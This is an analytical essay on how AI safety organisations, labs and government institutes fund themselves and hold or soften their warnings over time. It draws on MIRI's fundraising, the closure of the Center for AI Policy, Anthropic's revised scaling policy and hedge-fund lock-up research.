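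According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy then invited emergency applications from organisations that had lost FTX funding, but warned that it would apply a higher standard than before. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, nobody with both money and expertise is left to rescue the fund. Open Philanthropy could still help these organisations because Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, not FTX.

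FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX's estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million to repay customers. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, many times its value when the estate sold. The estate's sale was forced, much like those in the theory, except that the people demanding their money were defrauded customers who had no reason to care whether the investment was good.

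### MIRI asks its donors again

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a better test of donors' patience, because it asked for money four months after GPT-5's release and its warning is blunt. MIRI says that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

MIRI mostly did technical research until about 2022. It then concluded that such research was moving too slowly to prevent a disaster, and turned to alerting governments and the public. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 gave it enough money to go six years without a fundraiser. In an update on its finances, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve but did not know how many of its research donors would also fund its warnings.

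A year later, MIRI's reserves were heading for $10 million. It had spent about $7.1 million in 2025, the year its leaders published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It asked for $6 million to restore its reserves to two years of planned spending (MIRI, 2025) and raised $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money.

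The shortfall may not mean that support faded, since MIRI chose the target itself and described the result as its largest fundraiser ever. New donors outnumbered returning ones 195 to 155. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) suggests in a footnote that falling cryptocurrency prices might have reduced gifts from supporters who had been generous in earlier booms. If so, MIRI, like FTX's grantees, lost money because its donors were poorer.

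In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The new money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI raised a total of $16.3 million, with 61 percent coming from Moskovitz and 11 percent from the 350 people who answered the public appeal.

There is no sign here that donors had lost faith in the warning. But MIRI had not asked them for money in six years, so some could have lost faith and stopped supporting it without MIRI noticing. A large enough gift from one person also makes it hard to tell what other donors think.

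### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

No one rescued the Center for AI Policy. It opened in June 2023 to persuade the US Congress to pass strict AI laws, including compulsory safety audits and a government office that could block a dangerous model. By May 2025 it had ten employees and had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It needed $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left.

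Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, described in a public appeal how quickly this had happened. In 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting a new employee, but only one hour raising that person's salary for a year. In 2025 funding fell by more than half. Eight funders he approached, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and MIRI, gave nothing.

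According to Green-Lowe, none of the donors offered a specific criticism of the centre's work. They said other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, or that third parties had told them the centre was a poor use of money. One donor tried to estimate how much good the centre's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought laws this strong were worth pursuing even if they were unlikely to pass. He also argued that Congress might ignore AI for years and then act suddenly after a disaster, so somebody needed to have a bill and a list of contacts ready.

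The former employee who estimated spending on advocacy put more of the blame on the centre itself. It had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two of its founders early, and its staff disagreed about what it should be doing. But he also thought that funders set too high a standard for advocacy, partly because they employ far more researchers than people with political experience. A lobbyist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal wondered whether press stories about AI safety's wealthy backers had frightened some of them off.

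Neither side's reasons included a belief that the danger had been exaggerated. One founder had left partly because he expected superintelligence to arrive before the centre could achieve anything.

In other respects the case fits the theory of performance-based funding well. The centre was young, its goal was distant, and donors could see little of what happened in its meetings. Washington had turned against AI regulation, which made anyone lobbying for it look ineffective. Some donors also relied on what others said about the centre, so the eight refusals may represent far fewer than eight independent judgements. But the former employee's account leaves open the possibility that the donors were right about the centre.

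According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, staff used their last normal week to finish work that included a cost estimate for their proposed law. The opportunity Green-Lowe had been waiting for may have come in September 2026, when Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders were both voicing alarm about AI. Keeping the centre open until then, another 16 months, would have cost about $2.1 million, or 0.2 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. How well the centre would have used the opportunity depends on how far it had fixed its own problems.

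### Donors who get richer during the boom

Unlike a hedge fund's investors, donors to AI safety don't expect any money back, so they don't lose money when a year passes without a catastrophe. Many of them also share the beliefs of the people they fund.

The source of the donors' wealth matters even more. An AI safety donor who owns AI shares gains from an AI boom, so she has more to give as the technology she fears becomes more powerful. A short seller, by contrast, loses money for as long as a boom lasts.

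Donations could soon be much larger than anything the field has seen. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8 percent of the company. At a valuation of $380 billion, their pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away. Nobody can force them to pay, however, and much of the money may go to global health or political campaigns. According to Longterm Wiki, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025.

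Relying on donors who hold AI shares protects safety organisations while AI advances but exposes them if it stalls, because a stall would make the warnings look premature and reduce the donors' wealth at the same time. Suppose a donor has $1 billion in AI shares and gives away 5 percent a year, or $50 million. If the shares lose 70 percent of their value and doubts about the warnings lead her to give half the percentage she did before, the charities receive $7.5 million, a cut of 85 percent. The growth in funding since 2024 came during a boom, so it is no evidence that donors would be patient in a stall.

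### The price of friendly money

Safety organisations also lose some of their independence by accepting this support. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its safety policy. The new version calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might conduct the reviews.

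Organisations handle this conflict differently. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Astralis also refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff.

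Some critics think donors' investments in Anthropic already influence their grants. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is weak evidence of this, because Coefficient turns down many proposals, including ones it considers good. Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI also counts against the simplest version of the charge, since MIRI wants governments to stop the race that Anthropic is winning. Tallinn, who has also invested in Anthropic, helped to pay for the Center for AI Policy. Neither gift rules out a subtler bias, because a donor can sincerely believe that responsible companies are the best hope, and choose grantees who agree, without thinking about his shares.

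To limit the conflict, Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it or Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, invests in an AI company, the shares will by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is for neither to profit from a company its policy grants might affect. The arrangement doesn't cover gifts that charities may receive directly from Anthropic's founders and staff.

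Dependence on a few people would be a problem even if none of them owned AI shares, because a single donor's preferences can close off a whole kind of work. Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. He added that his organisation recommended such projects to other donors, so those projects needed another donor willing to fund them.

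Donors can also object to what a grantee says. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its support for a researcher over public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It has also said it does not want to recommend money for work likely to inflame public debate about AI. That rule may be sensible, but with so few important donors, an organisation has to consider which warnings they will accept.

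Coefficient has asked other funders to enter the field and correct its "blind spots", and there has been some progress. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a research charity, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. An organisation is safer with several funders than with one, although two of those three now distribute Moskovitz's money. The concentration of funding also affects the press, since Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

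### Government institutes

Government institutes face a different risk, because they depend on whoever wins the next election. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the US AI Safety Institute faced severe staff cuts, although nothing had happened since the election to make AI look less dangerous. Green-Lowe, whose own organisation closed within months, told Fortune (2025) that such cuts would badly damage the government's ability to study AI's dangers.

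The institute survived, but Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that it would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its title as Britain had done a few months earlier. By late 2026 the renamed centre was working with two federal research agencies on a programme that offers universities about $1.5 million each for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. An institute that depends on ministers can thus lose its position while evidence for its warnings is growing, and later regain some of that position without the warnings having been proved right.

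Britain's institute has raised money from outside the government. It runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. This gives the research some protection from a change of government, but it also means that companies whose models the institute tests help pay for its work.

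## How do institutions come to soften or drop their warnings?

An organisation can abandon its position without losing funding. In February 2026, the same month investors valued it at $380 billion, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it could not make its models safe enough. Critics said the company had given in to commercial pressure, while Anthropic said it was correcting a badly designed policy.

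### A test for capitulation

When an institution changes its position, an observer can ask whether the evidence about the danger had changed or the position had become more damaging to hold. New evidence points to honest revision. If only the damage grew, the institution probably capitulated. *AI 2027* moved its dates later when progress slowed and earlier when it sped up, which looks like revision. By contrast, George Soros's firm bought technology shares in 1999 after losing money betting against them, although the shares were no better value than before.

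An institution may also back away from a warning before anyone pressures it to, because it expects the warning to harm it. Or it may keep its view and change only the wording.

| Explanation | What changed beforehand | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Honest revision | Evidence about the danger | The institution names the evidence, and moves in either direction as evidence comes in |
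| Forced capitulation | Cost of holding the position | The old position returns if the pressure lifts |
| Early retreat | Expected cost | The change comes before the position has cost much |
| Change of words | Which arguments the audience will accept | The institution still asks for precautions against the same danger |

The test works less well when the position is a proposed remedy, because someone who learns that a remedy doesn't work has good reason to drop it, even if the danger is as great as ever. Anthropic defends itself largely on these grounds.

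### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. An early version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was more specific. In it, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety measures.

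Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the original 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened this exception, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

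Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic can't yet match them. The company also kept its existing safeguards and promised a public report on risks every three to six months.

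Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests of dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, since the research organisation RAND had judged that full protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

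Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he thought the company could then meet the old requirements only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down about as much. He expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would "mostly be seen as crying wolf". He wrote that the change did not come from a new belief that current models were highly dangerous or from a recent loss of hope in regulation.

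On this account, Anthropic had not learned that the danger was smaller, its models were approaching the thresholds, and keeping its promise was about to become much more burdensome. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race on, had "not yet arisen". By the test above, this was an early retreat.

Whether the retreat was justified depends on what a lone pause would have achieved. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing through the period in which AI takes off. In the model, they get through it in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. One laboratory's restraint does not slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. This supports Anthropic's reasoning about its rivals. But a pause might also persuade governments to impose the common rule.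 Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that could have prompted action, while Karnofsky expected people to be indifferent. Neither side had a precedent to draw on, because no leading laboratory had ever paused alone.

Karnofsky's other argument is about warnings. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls. Without the risk of having to stop, Anthropic may describe its models' dangers more candidly. A sceptic can reply that this risk gave the warning its force, because a company that declares its product dangerous and sells it anyway is easy to ignore.

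### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They write that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

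Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

Anthropic announced the February change on its website and Karnofsky defended it at length under his own name, so "quietly" is a poor description. The charge of commercial motive is harder to settle. Anthropic would soon sell shares, and the old policy could have stopped it from training its next product, so it had a financial reason to drop the policy as well as the reasons it gave. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks a company becomes dangerous once it believes that its dominance serves "the greater good". If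 he is right, Anthropic's sincerity is no defence, because the people arguing for the change may not notice how much the financial cost of the old policy has influenced them.

AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes a harsher view from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If she is right, Anthropic had little real commitment to give up. But Karnofsky credits the old policy with stronger defences against people who try to trick the Claude models into helping with biological or chemical weapons, which required work from many departments.

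One way to judge Anthropic's sincerity is by how hard it works for the collective rules it says are necessary. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning implied. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down was a step in that direction, but the Center for AI Safety alleges that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills.

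Anthropic's warnings became more forceful during 2026, but it gave up a promise to act on them unilaterally. Investors did not seem to mind the criticism, since the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Because the reversals came so close together, a shared pressure is a more likely cause than each company independently deciding its ban was wrong, although all four could have been reacting to the same wars.

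### Two laboratories with private alarms

Distrust can keep two laboratories from acting even when both have good evidence of danger. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two competing laboratories each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

Some invented numbers show why both may wait too long. Suppose that a danger, if real, would cost a laboratory 100, and that a safety project costs 5 and removes the danger from its own system. If the rival carries on regardless, the cautious laboratory also loses its place in the race, which costs it another 30. It should act when

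chance that the danger is real × 100 > 5 + 30 × chance that the rival carries on

A laboratory's threshold for acting is a 5 percent chance of danger if its rival is sure to act too, and 35 percent if the rival is sure to carry on. If both laboratories put the chance at 20 percent, both would be better off if both acted, but neither will act while it expects the other to carry on. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap", hysteresis being the tendency of a system to stay where its history has put it. Laboratories that already trusted each other would act on the same evidence.

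A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to share only its most frightening results, which can make the evidence it shares less persuasive. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, and a test gives an alarming result 80 percent of the time if it is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. If the rival knows that the laboratory ran one test and would have published any result, an alarming result should raise its estimate to 50 percent, which is enough to make it act even alone. But if the rival suspects that the laboratory ran five tests and would publish only an alarming result, the same result should raise its estimate to just 27 percent, and it carries on.

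Even if the warning is true, the rival discounts it, because a manipulative laboratory would have published the same thing. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check the evidence itself. The laboratory furthest ahead may therefore struggle to be believed, since its evidence may come from an AI system that nobody else can examine.

Evidence that makes a warning credible can also spur a rival to move faster. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that can warn about a dangerous capability only once it has verifiable evidence of it. The rival believes the warning, but also learns that the laboratory has made progress, and may speed up to catch up. Paying laboratories to report dangers produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to provoke a rival. Adding a narrower, confidential channel can greatly reduce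 this reaction.

These results are theoretical and don't show how often real laboratories hold back warnings. They do suggest that a laboratory can retreat without leaving a public trace, because privately raising its threshold for warnings doesn't require it to amend a published policy.

### Institutes that changed their names

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The politics had changed, but ministers did not argue that AI had become less dangerous.

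The institute's work changed less than its name. Its researchers went on studying whether models could escape human control, and later that year it launched its research fund, the Alignment Project. The government described the gravest dangers in different words but did not change its view of them. People who worried about biased algorithms lost more, because their subject was no longer a priority.

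The American institute changed more, in purpose as well as name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre kept its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Lutnick also asked it to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

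In both countries, politicians decided to rename the institute, so the new names show what those politicians found convenient and are poor evidence of what the institutes' scientists believe.

### Campaigners who changed the subject

Campaigners choose their own words, and the Center for AI Safety has changed the ones it uses. Its 2023 statement was a single sentence about extinction. The statement it organised in November 2026 does not include the word "extinction" and refers instead to AI that could "concentrate power and escape human control". Between the two statements, Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper treats advanced AI largely as a national security problem and borrows ideas from nuclear deterrence.

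The newer wording may be meant to hold a coalition together. Gary Marcus, who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, signed alongside Soares, who thinks it will unless governments stop it. Marcus probably wouldn't have signed a statement that mentioned extinction. The statement still mentions loss of control, so the new wording doesn't reflect a change of view.

The Future of Life Institute demanded more as it broadened its argument. Its 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause and already mentioned job losses as a concern. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. It listed economic obsolescence and threats to national security as risks alongside extinction.

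Some groups worried about AI catastrophe have also allied with child-safety campaigners. In July 2025 such an alliance helped defeat a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. These alliances make political sense when so few voters name AI as a top issue.

Campaigners who change their argument keep their original position only if the remedy they now propose still addresses the original danger. Letting states regulate AI could help with both chatbots that harm children and systems that escape control, while age checks on chatbots would help only with the first. An appeal to national security can even backfire, because a government that comes to see AI as a weapon may want to build it faster.

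### Joining the companies

Some people who feared advanced AI went to work on building it. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by a member of the effective altruism movement, argues that they helped create the danger. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent a way of training models on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also turned erratic text generators into useful assistants. Others in the movement helped show how predictably models improve with size, which made enormous training runs a safer investment.

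The essay also quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei, while at OpenAI, wanted to train one language model on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer. Many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. The essayist concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

"Capitulation" describes these early cases poorly. Amodei and Christiano were working on AI before there was much money in it or much mockery to escape, and both still warn about it, though they chose a course of action that other worried people think reckless. It is harder to judge whether someone who joins an AI company now has capitulated, because its shares can make an employee rich, and a reward for joining can bias a person's judgement as easily as a penalty for staying out.

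### The people who relied on the promise

An institution that drops a position lets down people who made plans around it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Another said that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints, but was surprised that he had seen so few details of who had promised what and who had acted on it.

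The loss to the AI safety field as a whole may be larger. One commenter guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and money had moved into plans built on conditional promises like Anthropic's. Under these plans, evaluators would detect a dangerous capability, and the company or the law would then require a response. Others in the discussion thought this was an overstatement.

The harm fell on the people who had defended Anthropic to cynics, and they will find it harder to defend the company's next promise. Cynics like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, lost nothing. He wrote, in a remark quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest belief in the policy.

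Other companies had relied on Anthropic's example too. Eleven have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs without publishing risk reports in return. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company more reason to loosen its own.

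A full explanation can repair some of the damage. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably after studying it closely. They think regaining the trust Anthropic lost depends on whether it follows through on the policy.

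## What funding and structure last through a long wait?

An institution can stand by an unpopular warning more easily if its backers can't withdraw their funding at short notice. The best evidence on whether this protection helps comes from finance, where many hedge funds restrict withdrawals by contract and researchers can compare them with funds that don't. Nobody has comparable records for charities that warn about AI.

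### Funds that make clients wait

*Overcoming limits of arbitrage* (Hombert and Thesmar, 2014) makes one change to Shleifer and Vishny's model, letting a fund decide at the outset how strongly its clients will react to losses. The fund can restrict withdrawals or accept only loyal clients, but it then earns lower fees. Funds whose investments could fall sharply in price before recovering would be hurt most by withdrawals, so they choose the most protection. Those investments also have the most room to rise afterwards. The model therefore predicts that protected funds will do better than others after a bad year, but no better after a good one.

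Hombert and Thesmar tested this on 4,426 fund-years (one fund's results for one year) between 1994 and 2007, leaving out funds with less than $15 million. They counted a year as bad if the fund earned less than short-term US government debt. Funds had a lock-up in 22 percent of the fund-years, lasting 12 months on average. Funds can also make clients give notice and then wait for a fixed withdrawal date, and Hombert and Thesmar classed these terms as long if they added up to at least three months.

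The restrictions did slow withdrawals. After a bad year, clients withdrew an extra 13 percent of assets from funds without a lock-up, compared with about 7 percent from funds that had one. In 2005, when a popular trade in convertible bonds went wrong, clients mostly left the funds that allowed quick withdrawals. Funds with tighter restrictions took in more money than they paid out.

Returns also followed the predicted pattern. After a bad year, the next year's return was 3.9 percentage points lower than usual for funds with short withdrawal terms and 1.4 points higher for funds with long ones, a gap of 5.3 points. After a year of gains above 20 percent, there was no significant difference. In a second database, with more than 15,000 fund-years, the gap after bad years was 4.3 points.

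The evidence for lock-ups alone is weaker. Their apparent benefit fell from 4.3 points to 2.5, and was no longer statistically significant, once the comparison accounted for differences in strategy. In the second database it was never significant. The study also can't show that restrictions caused any of the recoveries. If the model is right, funds choose long terms because they hold investments that tend to rebound, so a fund with a different portfolio might gain nothing by copying their contracts.

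Even the protected funds had little time by a charity's standards. The average dollar could leave a hedge fund within three months, or within eight and a half months if the fund had a lock-up. Linnainmaa and Moreira suggest why clients don't agree to wait longer. A client who commits her money for years suspects that the commitment will matter only if the manager turns out to be bad. If he turns out to be good, new clients will invest and dilute her share of the benefit from having trusted him early. She therefore wants better terms before she signs.

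The best lock-up in their model is therefore a compromise. The average new manager still sacrifices 1.46 percentage points of yearly return for his reputation, though this falls to 0.8 points among managers who survive the first year.

A donor considering a five-year grant to a young charity has a similar worry. If the charity does well, other donors would probably have funded it anyway, and if it does badly, she has to keep paying. Even with the grant, the charity has to impress a funder before the five years are up.

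### What Burry kept and what he sold

In 2005 Michael Burry's hedge fund, Scion Capital, began buying credit default swaps, contracts that gain value when borrowers fail to repay. Burry (2011) recalled in *Transcript of Michael Burry’s talk, “Missteps to Mayhem”* that he expected American housing to set off a crisis by 2007. He tried to raise a separate fund for this bet, which would have attracted only clients who understood what they were waiting for. It never opened because his investors were too sceptical, so he placed the bet in his existing fund.

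The contracts eventually covered $1.8 billion of mortgage bonds and $6.6 billion of corporate debt. The banks on the other side of the trade also supplied the prices Burry had to use to value his contracts. Those prices showed little sign of trouble in 2006, even though homeowners were defaulting early in record numbers. Burry moved the mortgage contracts into a "side pocket", a part of a fund that clients can't withdraw from until the manager sells what is in it.

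Many clients demanded their money back, and some threatened to sue. Burry closed his Hong Kong office, cut salaries and laid off staff. He also sold billions of dollars' worth of the corporate contracts, many for less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Those contracts covered companies such as AIG and Washington Mutual that later collapsed, and Burry estimated that selling them cost the fund billions in gains. The mortgage contracts began to pay off in 2007.

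So the side pocket protected only the investments Burry had put into it. He also imposed it after the trouble had started, when clients could easily take it for a trick to hide losses. They had little else to judge him by because, as he admitted, he had never told them much about what he was doing. A manager who tells clients in advance how long they may have to wait, and explains his reasoning along the way, might get through the same year with fewer threats.

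In 2025 Burry stopped managing outside money while he was betting against the AI boom through options on the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Palantir. His later firm, Scion Asset Management, had about $155 million in March and ended its registration with the American regulator on 10 November, according to CP24's *Investor Michael Burry of ‘Big Short’ fame deregisters Scion Asset Management* (2025). The Deep Dive's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Shuts Down Scion Asset Management* quotes an unverified letter, dated 27 October, promising to return investors' capital by the end of the year. Ren (2025), in *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?*, also reported that the firm would return outside capital.

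Michael Burry started a newsletter at $39 a month within days of closing his hedge fund. It already had more than 21,000 subscribers when *Michael Burry launches Substack newsletter after closing hedge fund* (2025) appeared. If all of them paid, it would bring in about $9.8 million a year, though the subscriber count may include free readers. Subscribers can cancel at any time, but cancellations wouldn't force him to sell investments when prices are low.

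Hedgeweek's *New short fund taps Burry as targets US private credit risks* reported in September 2026 that he had returned to the business as an adviser to a new fund that bets on falling prices. Only six such funds were left that spring, down from 54 in 2008.

### Lock-ups for a charity

A charity's nearest equivalent to a lock-up is a grant that lasts several years. Such grants protect its income better if they end in different years. Suppose a charity lives on three equal three-year grants, and an embarrassing year causes funders to halve whatever comes up for renewal. If one grant ends each year, the charity loses a sixth of its income. If all three end in that year, it loses half, just as it would have with yearly grants. Long grants also give some protection against new staff at the funder reversing earlier decisions, as happened when CalPERS cancelled its crash insurance under a new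 investment chief.

An endowment, a fund whose investment income pays for the work, gives far more protection at a far higher price. A charity that spends 4 percent of its endowment a year needs $250 million to pay for $10 million of work annually. If it spent the $250 million directly, it could pay for 25 years of that work even without earning any interest. An organisation that expects the dangerous period to come within ten years would be foolish to lock so much money away. One that thinks the danger could be 40 years off has a much better reason to want an endowment, but donors who share its view may feel no hurry to provide one.

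Reserves are more flexible, because the charity can spend them faster if the danger seems close. But reserves protect the charity only if they hold their value when donors lose interest, so a charity that warns about AI shouldn't keep its reserves in AI shares.

Many small donors are safer than one large donor if they decide separately. If each of ten equal donors has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, the charity is very unlikely to lose more than half its income. But donors who all read the same mocking headline may leave together. The charity must also appeal to small donors often, and because alarming appeals usually raise more than careful ones, it may feel pressed to exaggerate, much as Makarov's fund manager keeps buying to defend his position.

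The easiest way for an institution to protect itself is to do work that people value before they know whether its warning was right. For example, an evaluator that finds security flaws in today's models is useful even to people who think talk of extinction is absurd. But because this work is easier to fund, it may gradually take over until the organisation stops studying the danger it was set up to warn about.

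### How long the money lasts

A hypothetical example shows how these choices affect a charity's runway. The charity spends $10 million a year and has $15 million in reserve. Its income starts at $10 million but falls by 25 percent a year, beginning in the first year. The table shows its reserves at the end of each year, in millions of dollars, under three spending plans.

| Year | Income | Spends $10m throughout | Cuts to $7m at once | Cuts to $7m in year 3 |
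|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | Runs out | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | – | 2.9 | Runs out |
| 6 | 1.8 | – | Runs out | – |

Reserves worth 18 months of spending last a little over three years, because some income still comes in. Cutting spending by 30 percent immediately adds more than two years. An institution that waits two years to see whether donors return before making the same cut loses more than half of that extra time.

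If income keeps falling at this rate, the charity will receive at most another $30 million, however long it survives. With its reserves, that makes $45 million. To last ten years, it would have to spend no more than about $4.3 million a year, less than half its original budget. If income instead levelled off after the third year, a charity that had cut spending at once would last into its eighth year, while one that had kept spending $10 million a year would still run out in its fourth.

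The immediate cut is hard to make because it looks unnecessary in the first year. The charity would lay off nearly a third of its people and still end the year with more money than it started with. Critics might take the layoffs as a sign that the cause was failing, and remaining donors might agree. The calculation also leaves out redundancy pay and the cost of finding good staff again if donors come back.

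### The Bulletin and its clock

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. It has survived for eight decades, though no nuclear war has occurred in that time. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired, began giving much the same warning in 1946 but had dissolved by 1951.

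The *Bulletin* published a magazine with articles that readers could use whether or not a war was coming. It stopped printing at the end of 2008 and moved online, which is cheaper. By then it also covered climate change, and it later added biological threats and AI, so it no longer depended on public interest in a single danger.

Its best-known warning is the Doomsday Clock, which first appeared in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the time until he died in 1973, and a board of experts has set it since. The clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, as the Cold War was ending, and stood at 85 seconds in January 2026. The *Bulletin* has moved the hand away from midnight eight times, so its readers know that it can report good news.

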